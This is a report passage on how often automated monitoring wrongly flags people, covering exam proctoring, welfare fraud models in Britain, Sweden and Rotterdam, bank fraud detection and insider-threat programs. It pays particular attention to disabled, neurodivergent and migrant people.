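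In the first round, proctors rejected half of the fake alerts. Their guidelines let them confirm an alert if they saw irregular typing, which was also what the AI model was supposed to have detected. Duolingo then removed that criterion, added the presence of an outside resource as a new one, and told proctors to dismiss alerts when the video showed nothing suspicious. In the second round, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

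| Fake alerts that proctors rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All test takers | 50% | 71% |
| American, Canadian and French | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

The researchers chose the recordings at random from sessions with no sign of cheating, so the differences between nationalities must have come from how proctors interpreted the recordings, not from the AI model. Duolingo estimates that its model falsely flags about 1% of people who are not copy-typing. If that rate were the same for every nationality, the original guidelines would have made innocent Chinese test takers 2.6 times as likely as Western ones to have a violation confirmed. The revised guidelines reduced that ratio to 2.2 but raised the ratio for Indian test takers from 1.9 to 3.2, because rejections rose more for Western test takers. These ratios are imprecise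 because each nationality group had only 15 to 30 people per round.

A drawback of the revision was that proctors rejected more of the alerts that actually came from the AI model (13%, up from 9%). Nobody knows how many of those rejected alerts were correct.

Real false alerts would probably be harder for proctors to reject than these fake ones, because they flag people whose typing does resemble copying. The model had given most of the sessions chosen for the fake ones a very low chance of copy-typing, about 0.2% at the average score. The revised guidelines also still count "unusual body movements" and "irregular eye movements" as evidence of copy-typing, so a proctor could confirm a false alert about someone's typing because that person has a tic.

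Eye movements are particularly hard to judge. People may look at arbitrary spots while thinking, and proctors may be less consistent about gaze than about plagiarism, according to *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (Shih, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a Duolingo tool that plots where a person looked and lets the proctor jump to the corresponding moments in the video. A proctor can use it to find every glance to the left, but still has to decide why the person looked there.

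### Disability and accommodations

Universities nonetheless expect disabled students to attract extra flags. Many of these students have accommodations, which are approved changes to the exam or its rules. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Honorlock* guide, updated in December 2025, warns instructors that accommodations may generate additional flags in Honorlock, another proctoring product. For example, a student who leaves the chair to stretch or use a medical device may trigger the notice "Face not clearly visible". Ohio State's *Accessibility in Honorlock* also tells staff that the software may flag behavior that matches an accommodation. Both universities are describing what they expect, and neither gives a rate.

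The expectation is reasonable because Honorlock's rules conflict with some accommodations. The University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts* lists flags for one person talking and for sound above a threshold. A student allowed to read questions aloud will probably trigger at least one of these flags, even if they have read aloud in every exam. Ohio State says that certain key combinations also blur the screen and create a flag, which may affect shortcuts in assistive software.

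Correcting false flags falls mainly to instructors. According to Ohio State, Honorlock does not let them exempt one student from an exam's settings, so a student whose accommodation conflicts with a setting needs another form of proctoring. For other accommodated students, the university asks instructors to review the entire video and to assure students that flags for approved behavior won't count against them. Reviewing takes time, and participants in the workshop behind *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) observed that recorded exams with AI flags have increased that work. The approach also depends on the instructor knowing about the accommodation, so it doesn't help a student with undiagnosed ADHD.

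Proctorio denies that it discriminates against neurodiverse test takers and quotes a nursing instructor who saw students with ADHD perform better when using it. This observation is about grades, and a student can get a better grade on an exam while also being flagged more often. The instructor may still be right that some students concentrate better at home.

Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) write in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* that research has shown proctoring technology unfairly flags disabled students, but their own study consists of interviews and does not measure a flag rate.

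For a student project, Wegiriya built an experimental proctoring system that learned each student's habitual movements in mock exams and used them as a baseline for judging later behavior. It produced significantly fewer false positives in tests with student volunteers. Like other methods that compare people with their own past behavior, it should suit people whose movements are steady and frequent, but it might work less well if their symptoms increase under stress, because a mock exam is less stressful than a real one.

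The Louisville study included too few students with disabilities to analyze flag rates by disability. Some had disabilities such as vision impairments, which might require them to sit closer to or farther from the screen. Suppose 5% of students have ADHD and the software rates 18% of the others medium or high priority, the overall rate at Louisville. A study would need about 4,000 students, including 200 with ADHD, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 27% among those with ADHD.

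A large university could reach that number within a few exam seasons, and some testing companies may already have enough records. Duolingo's researchers say that gaze may vary widely across "neurotypes", and they have studied how extra time affects the performance of test takers with autism. If the company can link those records to performance, it could presumably link them to flags too. The count would still miss many disabled people, because test takers from countries with little disability support are less likely to request accommodations. The missed test takers would be counted in the comparison group, and any who were flagged more often would raise that group's rate and make the difference look smaller than it is.

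## Flag rates measured in welfare and bank fraud detection

Welfare agencies can count false flags more easily than exam companies can. They often know which claimants have reported an illness, their staff investigate flagged claims, and some also check random claims. The most informative figures come from Britain and Sweden, where machine-learning models have scored claims for signs of fraud or error. Neither model is known to use a personal baseline, so the results are only indirect evidence about software that looks for changes in a person's behavior. Banks do use personal baselines but publish much less about whom they flag.

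### Unequal flag rates and unequal fraud rates

When critics show that a system flags one group more often than another, the operator can reply, perhaps correctly, that the first group commits more fraud. Suppose a bank has 10,000 new accounts and 10,000 established ones, and 50 of the established accounts are fraudulent. The table shows two possibilities for the new accounts.

| Accounts | Fraudulent | Fraudulent and flagged | Innocent and flagged | Flag rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
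|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 50 | 40 | 199 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 17% |
| New, if fraud is ten times as common | 500 | 400 | 190 | 5.9% | 2.0% | 68% |
| New, if fraud is equally common | 50 | 40 | 550 | 5.9% | 5.5% | 7% |

A bank could flag new accounts about 2.5 times as often as established ones in either of two situations. In the first, fraud is ten times as common among new accounts, and an innocent new customer is no more likely to be flagged than an innocent established one. In the second, fraud is equally common in both groups, and an innocent new customer is nearly three times as likely to be flagged. The flag rates are the same in both situations, so telling which customers are treated worse requires comparing false-positive rates instead. In insider-threat detection, where wrongdoing is much rarer, a group's flag rate and false-positive rate are nearly equal.

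Unequal false-positive rates are stronger evidence of unfairness, but they don't prove that the scores are biased. Suppose a bank has 10,000 new accounts and 10,000 established ones. It accurately sorts them into a risky class, where 10% are fraudulent, and a safe class, where 1% are, and it flags the whole risky class. If that class contains 3,000 new accounts and 1,000 established ones, one flag in ten is correct in both groups, but the bank flags 28% of innocent new customers and only 9% of innocent established ones. The rates differ because innocent new customers more often resemble dishonest ones, not because the scores are wrong.

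The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports traces the public argument over these measures to a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts used to assess defendants. ProPublica objected that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals more often than others, and the software's developer rejected that measure of bias. According to Lighthouse, governments tend to prefer measures based on how reliable the predictions are, while civil rights groups look at who gets investigated.

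Settling the factual part of such a dispute requires investigating a random sample of claims to measure how common fraud or error is in each group, regardless of which claims the software flags. If an agency investigates only the people its software flags, it will find most of its fraud in the groups it already suspects, and a model trained on those cases will flag those groups again.

### Advance payments of Universal Credit in Britain

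Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to select requests for staff to check before paying. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the software as a supervised machine-learning classifier, which is trained on labeled past cases. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the training data were past claimants' records and fraud referrals. The model therefore selects requests that resemble earlier suspected fraud. DWP has not disclosed the full list of inputs.

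The department published group figures for April 2024 to March 2025 in a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It compares how often the model referred each group to staff and how often those referrals were "correct", which means that staff then refused the advance. Both figures are ratios to a comparison group, such as claimants aged 35 to 44 or UK nationals. DWP does not give false-positive rates, but they can be estimated from the ratios. If p is the precision for the comparison group, then

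ratio of wrong referrals per applicant = referral ratio × (1 − correct-referral ratio × p) / (1 − p)

DWP does not publish p either, but its other figures suggest that p is low. Requests referred by the model were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random sample, and fraud and error accounted for at most £60 million of the £800 million paid in advances. If the share of fraudulent requests is similar to the share of money lost, at most about 22% of referrals were correct. The last column below assumes that p is 20% for every comparison group. Because most applicants are innocent, that column is also a fair approximation of the ratio between false-positive rates.

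| Group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Estimated ratio of wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Not a UK national | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Claiming as a couple | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

Of the results for these systems, the one for illness comes closest to measuring false flags on disabled people. Claimants who answered yes to a question about disabilities, illnesses or ongoing conditions were referred at slightly more than a third of the rate of other claimants. Their estimated rate of wrong referrals was also lower, and would remain lower unless precision in the comparison group exceeded 79%. This runs against the expectation that disabled people attract more false flags. One possible reason is that people making fraudulent requests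 rarely report an illness, so the model has learned to associate illness with honest claims.

This doesn't show that the model treats autistic people or people with ADHD well. The question covers conditions as different as asthma and autism, and it misses people who have no diagnosis or choose not to mention one. DWP could not analyze disability as the law defines it because too few of the referred claimants had completed its equality questionnaire to meet the department's 70% minimum response rate.

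Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. People often cite this analysis as evidence of bias against disabled people, but a statistically significant disparity can favor either group, and the later figures for illness favor people who reported one.

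The model does worst on age. It referred claimants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, although referrals in the older group were much less likely to be correct. A higher rate of fraud among older claimants could explain their more frequent referrals, but not the lower accuracy of those referrals. DWP concedes that the model is not working as well for these claimants as it would expect.

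The referral ratio was 49 for people aged 66 and over. They made up only 0.1% of the requests, because people of that age can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or by moving from an older benefit. DWP rightly urges caution about a figure from such a small group. Still, these claimants are atypical for this system, and a model trained on past cases would have had few examples of them.

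The figures for nationality resemble those for the bank that sorts its accounts accurately into two classes. Referrals of foreign nationals were about as likely to be correct as referrals of UK nationals, which is consistent with a higher rate of fraud among requests made in foreigners' names. DWP stresses that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a higher rate would not mean that foreigners commit more fraud. Foreign applicants were still at least 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred wrongly, whatever the value of p.

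DWP counts an outcome as "good" when a group's two ratios move in the same direction. This is a weak test, as the figures for couples show. The model referred couples slightly less often than single people, and those referrals were correct only about a quarter as often. Both ratios are below 1, so couples pass. Yet an innocent couple was about as likely to be referred as an innocent single person, and more likely if over 20% of the referrals of single people were correct.

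The department's main defense is that a wrong referral does little harm. Staff make every decision, and they don't see the risk score or know whether the model made the referral. They also receive some requests that the model rated low-risk, which should make them less inclined to assume guilt. When they approve a referred request, the median delay is one day. People who are refused can ask again. These are real safeguards, and hiding the source of a referral is better than showing a reviewer an alert. But the median doesn't show how long the longest waits are, and people ask for an advance because they need money quickly. Counting every refusal as a correct referral also hides any mistakes staff make, because an innocent claimant refused for not producing the right document in time would count as a success for the model.

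The model scores almost a million people a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, and its benefits look small by comparison. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that it directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. DWP credits its other controls with preventing far more fraud.

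The model was still in use in April 2026, and DWP had not yet done the retraining it promised in July 2025. The department sent a parliamentary committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026, according to the listing for DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The following month, the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it accepted the department's assurance that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This doesn't rule out a disparity, because other inputs can vary with nationality. If the model already excluded nationality in 2024–25, it still referred foreign nationals more than twice as often.

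In October 2026, a member of parliament asked DWP how many claims its AI models had referred for investigation and what the rates were by protected characteristic. DWP gave no rates and replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is compatible with the advances model, which refers requests to staff for review. DWP is now testing another model to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Those claimants have a payment history, so it would at least be possible to compare each claimant with their own past behavior.

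### Parental benefit in Sweden

Sweden's data are older but more directly relevant to the objection about true risk. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to select applications for temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who stay home from work with a sick child. The agency has refused to disclose the model's inputs, so outsiders can't tell whether the model compared parents with their own earlier claims, with other parents or only with past cases of error.

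Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained the outcomes of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the cases, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The journalists got the data from the agency's supervisory body, which had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally. They used the random cases to estimate how many people in each group, among the roughly 978,000 applicants, had made no mistake, and calculated how often the model selected those people.

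| Group and comparison | Selection ratio | False-positive ratio | Precision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background / Swedish background | About 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree / degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below median / above | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence is clearest for women. Higher risk doesn't explain why the model selected so many of them. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, and the women the model selected were slightly less likely than the selected men to have made one. The second comparison matters because the model selected only about one applicant in 190, and women could be more common among the very riskiest cases even if their average risk were no higher. The random sample is small enough to miss a difference of about five percentage points between the sexes, if around a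 fifth of applications contain a mistake, but even a difference that large would not obviously account for the gap in selection rates.

The evidence on the other three groups is more mixed. The model selected innocent people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as innocent people with a Swedish background, but its selections of people with a foreign background were also more often correct. Judged by precision, the model treated people with a Swedish background worse. Lighthouse adds that all the disadvantaged groups made up a larger share of the people selected than of the people with mistakes in the random sample. This weakens the defense but does not refute it, since a model that picks only extreme cases can overrepresent a group whose average risk is only somewhat higher.

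The mistakes counted here may be honest ones. When the agency estimated fraud from a separate random check, it treated any application with at least two wrongly paid days as intentional, which classified nearly a quarter of the faulty applications as fraudulent. With a cutoff of four days, the share would have been just over 6%. A parent who often mixes up dates would count as a true positive in the 2017 data and might count as a fraudster in the agency's estimate. Measuring false positives against a standard like this understates how often the system burdens people who meant no harm.

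Nobody has published the Swedish results by whether the parent or child is disabled, which is a serious gap for a benefit tied to illness. Parents of a chronically ill child often claim far more days than other parents. If the model treated frequent claims as suspicious, it would have selected these families repeatedly, but this is impossible to check because the model's inputs are secret.

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that being selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and that its models are more accurate than random selection. Lighthouse responds that investigations are invasive and can leave people without money they are entitled to.

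The agency had also designed its own fairness test, which the 2017 model would have passed. A group fails the initial check if its share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Women would have passed, since they made up 56% of the random sample and, at the ratio above, about two-thirds of those the model selected. People with university degrees would have failed because their share had halved. The agency would then have checked whether their share of the correct selections was within ten points of their share of all selections. It was, so the model needed no adjustment. Neither check compares how often innocent people in different groups are selected.

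The agency has since withdrawn the model. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and in September the agency told IMY that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model was lawful, because the agency had stopped using it and had no current plans to resume (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). Computer Weekly described the withdrawal as following IMY's intervention.

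Försäkringskassan is still developing its risk scoring. Its 2026 report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, describes work on new risk-based selection profiles. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026), an audit of seven agencies including Försäkringskassan, notes indications of ethnic discrimination in government decisions about support and checks.

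### Rotterdam's reconstructed model

Outsiders know more about how Rotterdam's model worked than about how often it was wrong. The Dutch city began using it in 2017 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that it took 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and mental health history. This too was a trained model rather than a personal baseline.

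With the model file and training data, journalists could change a fictional person's details and see how the score changed. According to an account of the work republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the characteristics that affected the score included being a parent, being a woman, being young and not being fluent in Dutch. An experiment like this isolates the effect of one trait, which flag rates from a working system can't do. But the journalists had no record of which flagged people had broken the rules, so they could not calculate false-positive rates or test the objection about true risk.

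Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors warned that some of its data could bias its results and that citizens could not find out whether it had flagged them. Lighthouse Reports found that the city had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. For most such systems, then, evidence of unequal false flags is lacking partly because the rates have not been measured.

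### Card payments and new bank accounts

Bank fraud detection more closely resembles the baseline systems used in offices. A card issuer typically keeps a running profile of each customer's usual spending amounts, types of shop, countries and intervals between purchases. When someone tries to pay, software compares the payment with that profile and usually combines the result with a score from a model trained on past fraud. If the combined score is too high, the bank blocks the payment or asks the customer to confirm it. Blocking a genuine payment is called a false decline.

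New customers are hard to assess in both parts of this process. Their profiles are based on a short history, like a new recruit's baseline. The trained model may also treat a new account as a warning sign in itself, since people who open accounts to commit fraud often use them quickly and then abandon them. Raising the threshold for a few weeks helps with the profile but not with the trained model, which will keep scoring a new customer as risky until the account is older, however regular the spending is.

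Recent migrants are likely to show several of these signs at once. They may have a new account, address and phone number, and make regular transfers to another country. Each is ordinary for someone who has just moved, but software that adds them up could give an honest migrant the same score as a criminal using a false identity. Some of these signs disappear with time, but someone who has banked in the country for five years may still send money abroad every month, which remains unusual in a peer comparison.

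Someone who makes one or two large purchases a year, at unpredictable times, is in the same position as an employee with rare bursts of work. The purchases still get flagged even if the customer has a long history with the bank. Impulsive spending is sometimes associated with ADHD, but a diagnosis doesn't indicate how often a person spends this way.

Banks could measure false flags more easily than employers can. When a bank wrongly declines a payment, the customer usually confirms that it was genuine, so the bank learns of its mistake within minutes. Mistaken account closures are harder to assess because the customer may never get the chance to disprove the suspicion. Banks seldom publish either error rate by disability or length of residence.

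Researchers have therefore relied on synthetic data. The best-known public collection is the Bank Account Fraud suite, which a team led by the fraud-detection company Feedzai released in 2022. It has six datasets, each with a million synthetic bank account applications generated from a real bank's records. About 1% of the applications are fraudulent. The applicants are opening new accounts, so the data contains no spending profiles. The models tested on it are trained on past fraud.

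The suite's standard test sets the threshold so that a model flags 5% of innocent applicants overall. If the model catches half of the fraud, only about 9% of its flags are correct. The test then compares the false-positive rate for applicants aged 50 and over with the rate for younger applicants. In the base dataset, fraud is more common among older applicants, and models trained on it also tend to flag innocent older people more often. As in the example of the two risk classes, this can happen without any fault in the scores. The other five datasets vary the size of the groups, their fraud rates and how easily a model can tell fraudulent from honest applications in each group, so researchers can test these explanations separately.

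The age comparison is a historical benchmark, not a measurement of any bank's current practice. It also reveals little about migrants or disabled people, because the data don't include nationality or disability. The data do include how many months applicants have lived at their current and previous addresses, and the age of any earlier account. A researcher could use these fields to compare false-positive rates for people who have just moved and people who have been settled for years. The results would apply only to the synthetic applicants, but a bank could run the same comparison on its own records.

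## Interviews, complaints and official inquiries

Interviews and complaints can show what people were doing when the software flagged them, what they do to avoid being flagged and how a review affects them, all of which flag rates leave out. They can't provide a false-positive rate, because people with bad experiences are more likely to come forward and nobody counts those who had no trouble. One truthful account is enough to prove that a harm can happen, but accounts alone can't show that it happens more often to disabled people. Official inquiries can sometimes get closer to a rate because investigators can ask for the organization's records, if it kept them.

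### Students with exam accommodations

Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 students at US colleges who had official exam accommodations and had taken a proctored online exam in the previous two years. They recruited five at their own university and the rest through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Fifteen students reported a mental health condition such as anxiety or depression, and seven reported a learning disability, a category that included ADHD. They did not count autistic students separately. Their definition of proctoring ranged from software that locks the browser to a live proctor watching by webcam. The students mostly described being monitored through fixed rules and human judgment, not through comparison with their own past exams.

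The researchers grouped the answers into three themes. Being watched made students anxious and distracted them from the exam. Students also weighed the intrusion against benefits such as taking exams at home, and most accepted the need to prevent cheating. Finally, proctoring exposed things they wanted to keep private, most often their homes.

One student in the study, P17, uses a screen magnifier and leans forward to see better. A live proctor flagged both actions until P17 reached the maximum number of flags and the exam ended partway through. When P17 explained, the proctor said they were following procedure. On the retake, a more lenient proctor flagged P17 less often. P17's eyesight had presumably not changed, so the difference probably came from the proctor.

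A limit on flags is especially hard on students who have extra time. Suppose a student's innocent movements trigger flags at random, averaging four an hour, and the exam ends at the twelfth flag. In a two-hour exam, the student has an 11% chance of reaching the limit. With time and a half, the exam lasts three hours and the chance rises to 54%. P17 tries to finish quickly to reduce the number of flags and the amount of video to review. A student with extra time who did the same would be giving up the accommodation to avoid suspicion.

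Other students try to look innocent. One bites her nails, so she put up a sign telling herself to keep her hands out of her mouth. Another explains to the camera why they are getting up when they need a pain reliever. Seven students said that anxiety or the effort of controlling their behavior made it harder to focus.

This effort can make the problem worse. P14, who has ADHD, described trying to sit still and look straight ahead, failing, and then worrying about what the people watching would think. As the anxiety rose, P14's hands flapped and feet moved. Proctoring software had previously flagged another student, P6, for leaving the frame and for stimming, a repetitive movement that many neurodivergent people use to calm themselves or concentrate. P6 said he was nervous that involuntary movements would affect his result. Fear of being flagged can therefore cause the movements that get a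 student flagged, which gives the student more reason to be afraid next time.

The interviews support most of this loop, but they don't measure whether the extra movement leads to extra flags. Kwapisz and colleagues had only the students' recollections, and their diagram of the cycle runs from anxiety to fear of misunderstanding to lost concentration and back to anxiety, with no separate step for flags. Twelve students said they felt anxious or stressed in exams generally, so proctoring is not the only cause of their anxiety. The interviewers also asked what students did to avoid accusations of cheating, which assumes that they did something.

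Comparing people with their own past behavior would not necessarily break the loop. P17 tries to keep still but slips back into old habits during long exams, which would look like a change from a baseline set in the opening minutes.

### Claims by disability advocates

In *Ableism And Disability Discrimination In New Surveillance Technologies*, a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, Brown, Shetty and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that proctors and proctoring software are more likely to flag disabled students. They cite earlier articles by critics of proctoring, including one by Brown, and a survey by the National Disabled Law Students Association about the online bar exams of 2020. Students in that survey said the rules conflicted with their needs, such as longer bathroom breaks or the use of screen readers and dictation.

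As with Honorlock's rules, this reasoning is strong where a rule flags something a disability requires. It is weaker for gaze and fidgeting, because laboratory studies found small or inconsistent differences between groups.

Some of the harm may never appear in a record of flags. Brown and colleagues include an account by Courtney Bergan, a neurodivergent person with low vision who took the Law School Admission Test with a remote proctor. Bergan had approval for breaks to eat, take medication and use the restroom, but the proctor refused them and told Bergan to stay in view. By the last section, Bergan was clicking through answers just to finish. In the interviews by Kwapisz and colleagues, a student who could not reach the proctor finished an exam in a wet diaper.

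### The California bar exam

California held its first online bar exam, the test for new lawyers, in October 2020. The State Bar of California says 8,920 people took it online. The software company ExamSoft supplied the proctoring. Bloomberg Law's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020) lists food, phones and gaze among the reasons for flags. These are signs of rule-breaking, not departures from an applicant's own past behavior. ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* gives the number of people at each later stage.

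| Stage | People | Share of online test takers |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
| Flagged for review | 3,190 | 35.8% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% |
| Violation affirmed by January 8, 2021 | 47 | 0.5% |
| Notice still pending on that date | 6 | 0.1% |

If only those 47 people broke the rules, the flags had a precision of about 1.5% and a false-positive rate of about 35%. Both figures are rough, because the State Bar required "clear and convincing evidence" and so may have cleared some people who did break a rule, and because breaking a rule is not always cheating. Even if staff cleared nine rule-breakers for every one they caught, precision would be only about 15%.

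The share of applicants who came under formal suspicion varied widely by state. New York had 5,150 online test takers and investigated 13. At that rate, California would have pursued about 23 people instead of 432. ExamSoft says each state decides what counts as a violation, so the gap probably reflects differences in rules and review more than differences in behavior.

The State Bar of California told the ABA Journal that staff had reviewed the flagged videos and that managers had then reviewed the cases that led to notices. But Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented some of the applicants, said the State Bar had sent the notices without any human review of the files.

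According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), applicants had ten days to respond to a short summary of the evidence, such as that the software had detected no sound, and could not watch the video before responding. EFF reported that many Lenovo laptop users seemed to have been flagged because the software could not access the built-in microphone. Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* (2020) describes a procedure in which applicants could get the video for a hearing only if staff had upheld the notice and the violation was of a type applicants could dispute.

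ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reported that the State Bar would withhold the scores of applicants who contested a violation and would not let them take the February exam. The State Bar later let them register for that exam while their cases continued.

EFF suspects that stimming caused some flags. That is plausible, but the reported figures don't separate disabled applicants from others. Because 36% of all applicants were flagged, no group's flag rate could have been more than 2.8 times the average. A larger disparity could have arisen only later, when the State Bar decided which applicants would receive notices and which notices to uphold.

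### Security clearances and insider threat

People who handle state secrets have similar fears. *In National Security, Autistic Employees Are in the Closet. Here's Why* (2023), by Cortney Weinbaum, a researcher at the nonprofit RAND, describes interviews with intelligence officers, service members and other government staff. Many of them contacted the team after hearing about its study, so they are not a representative sample. Most were hiding a diagnosis or avoiding getting one. Those with security clearances worried that investigators would read stimming, lack of eye contact or indirect answers as signs of possible spying.

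According to RAND's *Why National Security Needs Neurodiversity*, a former polygraph examiner was among those who worried about how many candidates fail because their behavior seems suspicious. An examiner's concern carries more weight than a candidate's, but the interviews record fears about what investigators might do and don't establish how often it happens.

Weinbaum writes that the RAND team found no evidence that clearance investigators or polygraph examiners have access to research or training on how neurodivergent candidates might behave differently. This finding is about the preparation they receive and doesn't establish whether, or how often, they wrongly suspect people.

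Another RAND study, *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023), also found a gap in training. Staff who vet applicants learn about cognitive bias, but their training does not prepare them to deal with applicants from diverse backgrounds. The clearance process collects no data on neurodivergence, so nobody can check whether neurodivergent applicants fail more often.

A clearance investigator has usually just met the candidate, but staff who monitor current employees for insider threat can compare each employee with that person's past behavior. The Behavioral Threat Analysis Center, a US defense center, advises these staff in its bulletin *Objective Reporting* (2025) to replace judgments in their reports, such as "He was anxious", with observations such as "He shook his leg frequently". According to the bulletin, reports written this way can help identify deviations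 from baseline behavior.

This is good advice, within limits. Colleagues can confirm that an employee has always shaken his leg, though not what he was feeling. But people seldom report ordinary behavior, so his file may contain one report of leg-shaking and no record of the hundreds of other meetings in which he did it, which leaves the reviewer without a baseline.

The bulletin also attributes 55% of communication about attitudes and feelings to movement and posture. It cites a 1967 study of inconsistent messages, but says real life may differ slightly. Relying so heavily on body language is risky for autistic people, because observers in some credibility experiments judged them as more deceptive.

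Hiding a condition can disturb a behavioral baseline. RAND describes employees who mask, meaning they suppress or disguise their neurodivergent behavior, which causes stress and exhaustion. Others go without medication that helps them. If someone masks for a year and then can no longer keep it up, colleagues may report a sudden change in behavior, even though the person has only stopped masking.

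### A security unit that chose its own targets

Innocent people can also come under suspicion even when no behavioral baseline is used. The US Commerce Department's Investigations and Threat Management Service had 11 criminal investigators in 2021, and its duties had included insider-threat detection since 2014. Its investigators decided whom to pursue and had email searched for keywords.

In July 2021, minority-party staff of the Senate Commerce Committee accused the unit of "race-based targeting" that disproportionately affected employees of Chinese ancestry. The staff, who had conducted more than 100 interviews and heard from over two dozen whistleblowers, reported that the unit had targeted divisions with comparatively large numbers of Asian-American employees. Techdirt's *Oversight Report Says Commerce Dept. Investigative Unit Went Rogue* (2021) quotes a passage in which whistleblowers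 said agents had orders to run ethnic surnames through secure databases even without evidence of a threat.

The Department of Commerce's own review, *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021), came out in September and confirmed that the unit had arranged searches of four bureaus' servers for terms that included Mandarin phrases. Some terms named Chinese programs that recruit foreign experts, while others were as general as "thousand". The reviewers found no evidence of surname searches and no "firsthand or documentary evidence" that bias had motivated specific cases. They still recommended eliminating the unit because it lacked legal authority and had poor training, records and oversight. The department then shut it down, as Axios' *Commerce Department shutters security unit accused of racial profiling* (2021) reported.

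The reports conflict over the surname searches, but much of the remaining disagreement is about motive and effect. The department looked for prejudice behind individual cases, while the Senate staff also described whom the unit's methods affected. A search for Mandarin phrases may serve a legitimate investigation into recruitment programs and still mostly pick out people who write in Chinese. Monitoring software has no motives, so an inquiry that looked only for prejudice would clear it no matter how unequally it flagged people.

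The department's failure to find evidence of bias is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the unit often did not document its email searches and some former agents declined to be interviewed. The review team came mostly from the department's Office of the General Counsel, which had itself advised the unit. The Senate staff's evidence has weaknesses too. Some witnesses were anonymous, and agents of the department's inspector general who took over the recruitment cases had seen no reason to believe that bias was a motive. Neither report compares how often the unit investigated Asian-American employees with how often it investigated others, which would be the most useful comparison.

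Both reports show that suspicion can last for years. The unit had about 1,945 open cases when the review began, although many concerned letters to the secretary of commerce rather than employees. The reviewers estimated that up to 90% had been inactive since before 2020. They could find only two cases that had led to criminal charges. An open case may look much like a finding of guilt to a manager considering a promotion. The Senate Commerce Committee staff describe a department attorney who was never accused of wrongdoing but had received no pay-grade increase in the nearly ten years since an investigation.

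### Whether to disclose a diagnosis

People who expect to look suspicious can explain themselves in advance. An investigator who knows that a candidate is autistic might not mistake averted eyes for evasion. But the candidate can't take the information back, and may face stigma even if no investigator would have been suspicious.

According to RAND, federal civilian employees must declare themselves "severely disabled" to get accommodations, even noise-canceling headphones or meeting agendas sent in advance. Some military personnel who managed their ADHD well with medication told RAND that they had to choose between the medication and their eligibility to deploy.

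Whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on probabilities that employees seldom know. Suppose it would reduce the yearly chance of a damaging review from 5% to 2%, and the harm from stigma would occur only once. Over one year, disclosure is worthwhile only if a damaging review would be at least 33 times as harmful as the stigma. Over ten years, disclosure reduces the chance of at least one such review from 40% to 18%, so a review would need to be only about five times as harmful. A new employee who plans to stay therefore has more reason to disclose than someone about to leave, but few organizations publish the flag rates needed for this calculation.

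Disclosing a disability doesn't always work. The students Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed all had official accommodations from their universities, but a proctor still flagged one student, P17, for using a magnifier. Telling the proctor directly might help, but some students did not want a stranger to know about their disability. Another student, P8, found a better solution by telling the disability office that being watched made it hard to concentrate, and was able to opt out of video monitoring.

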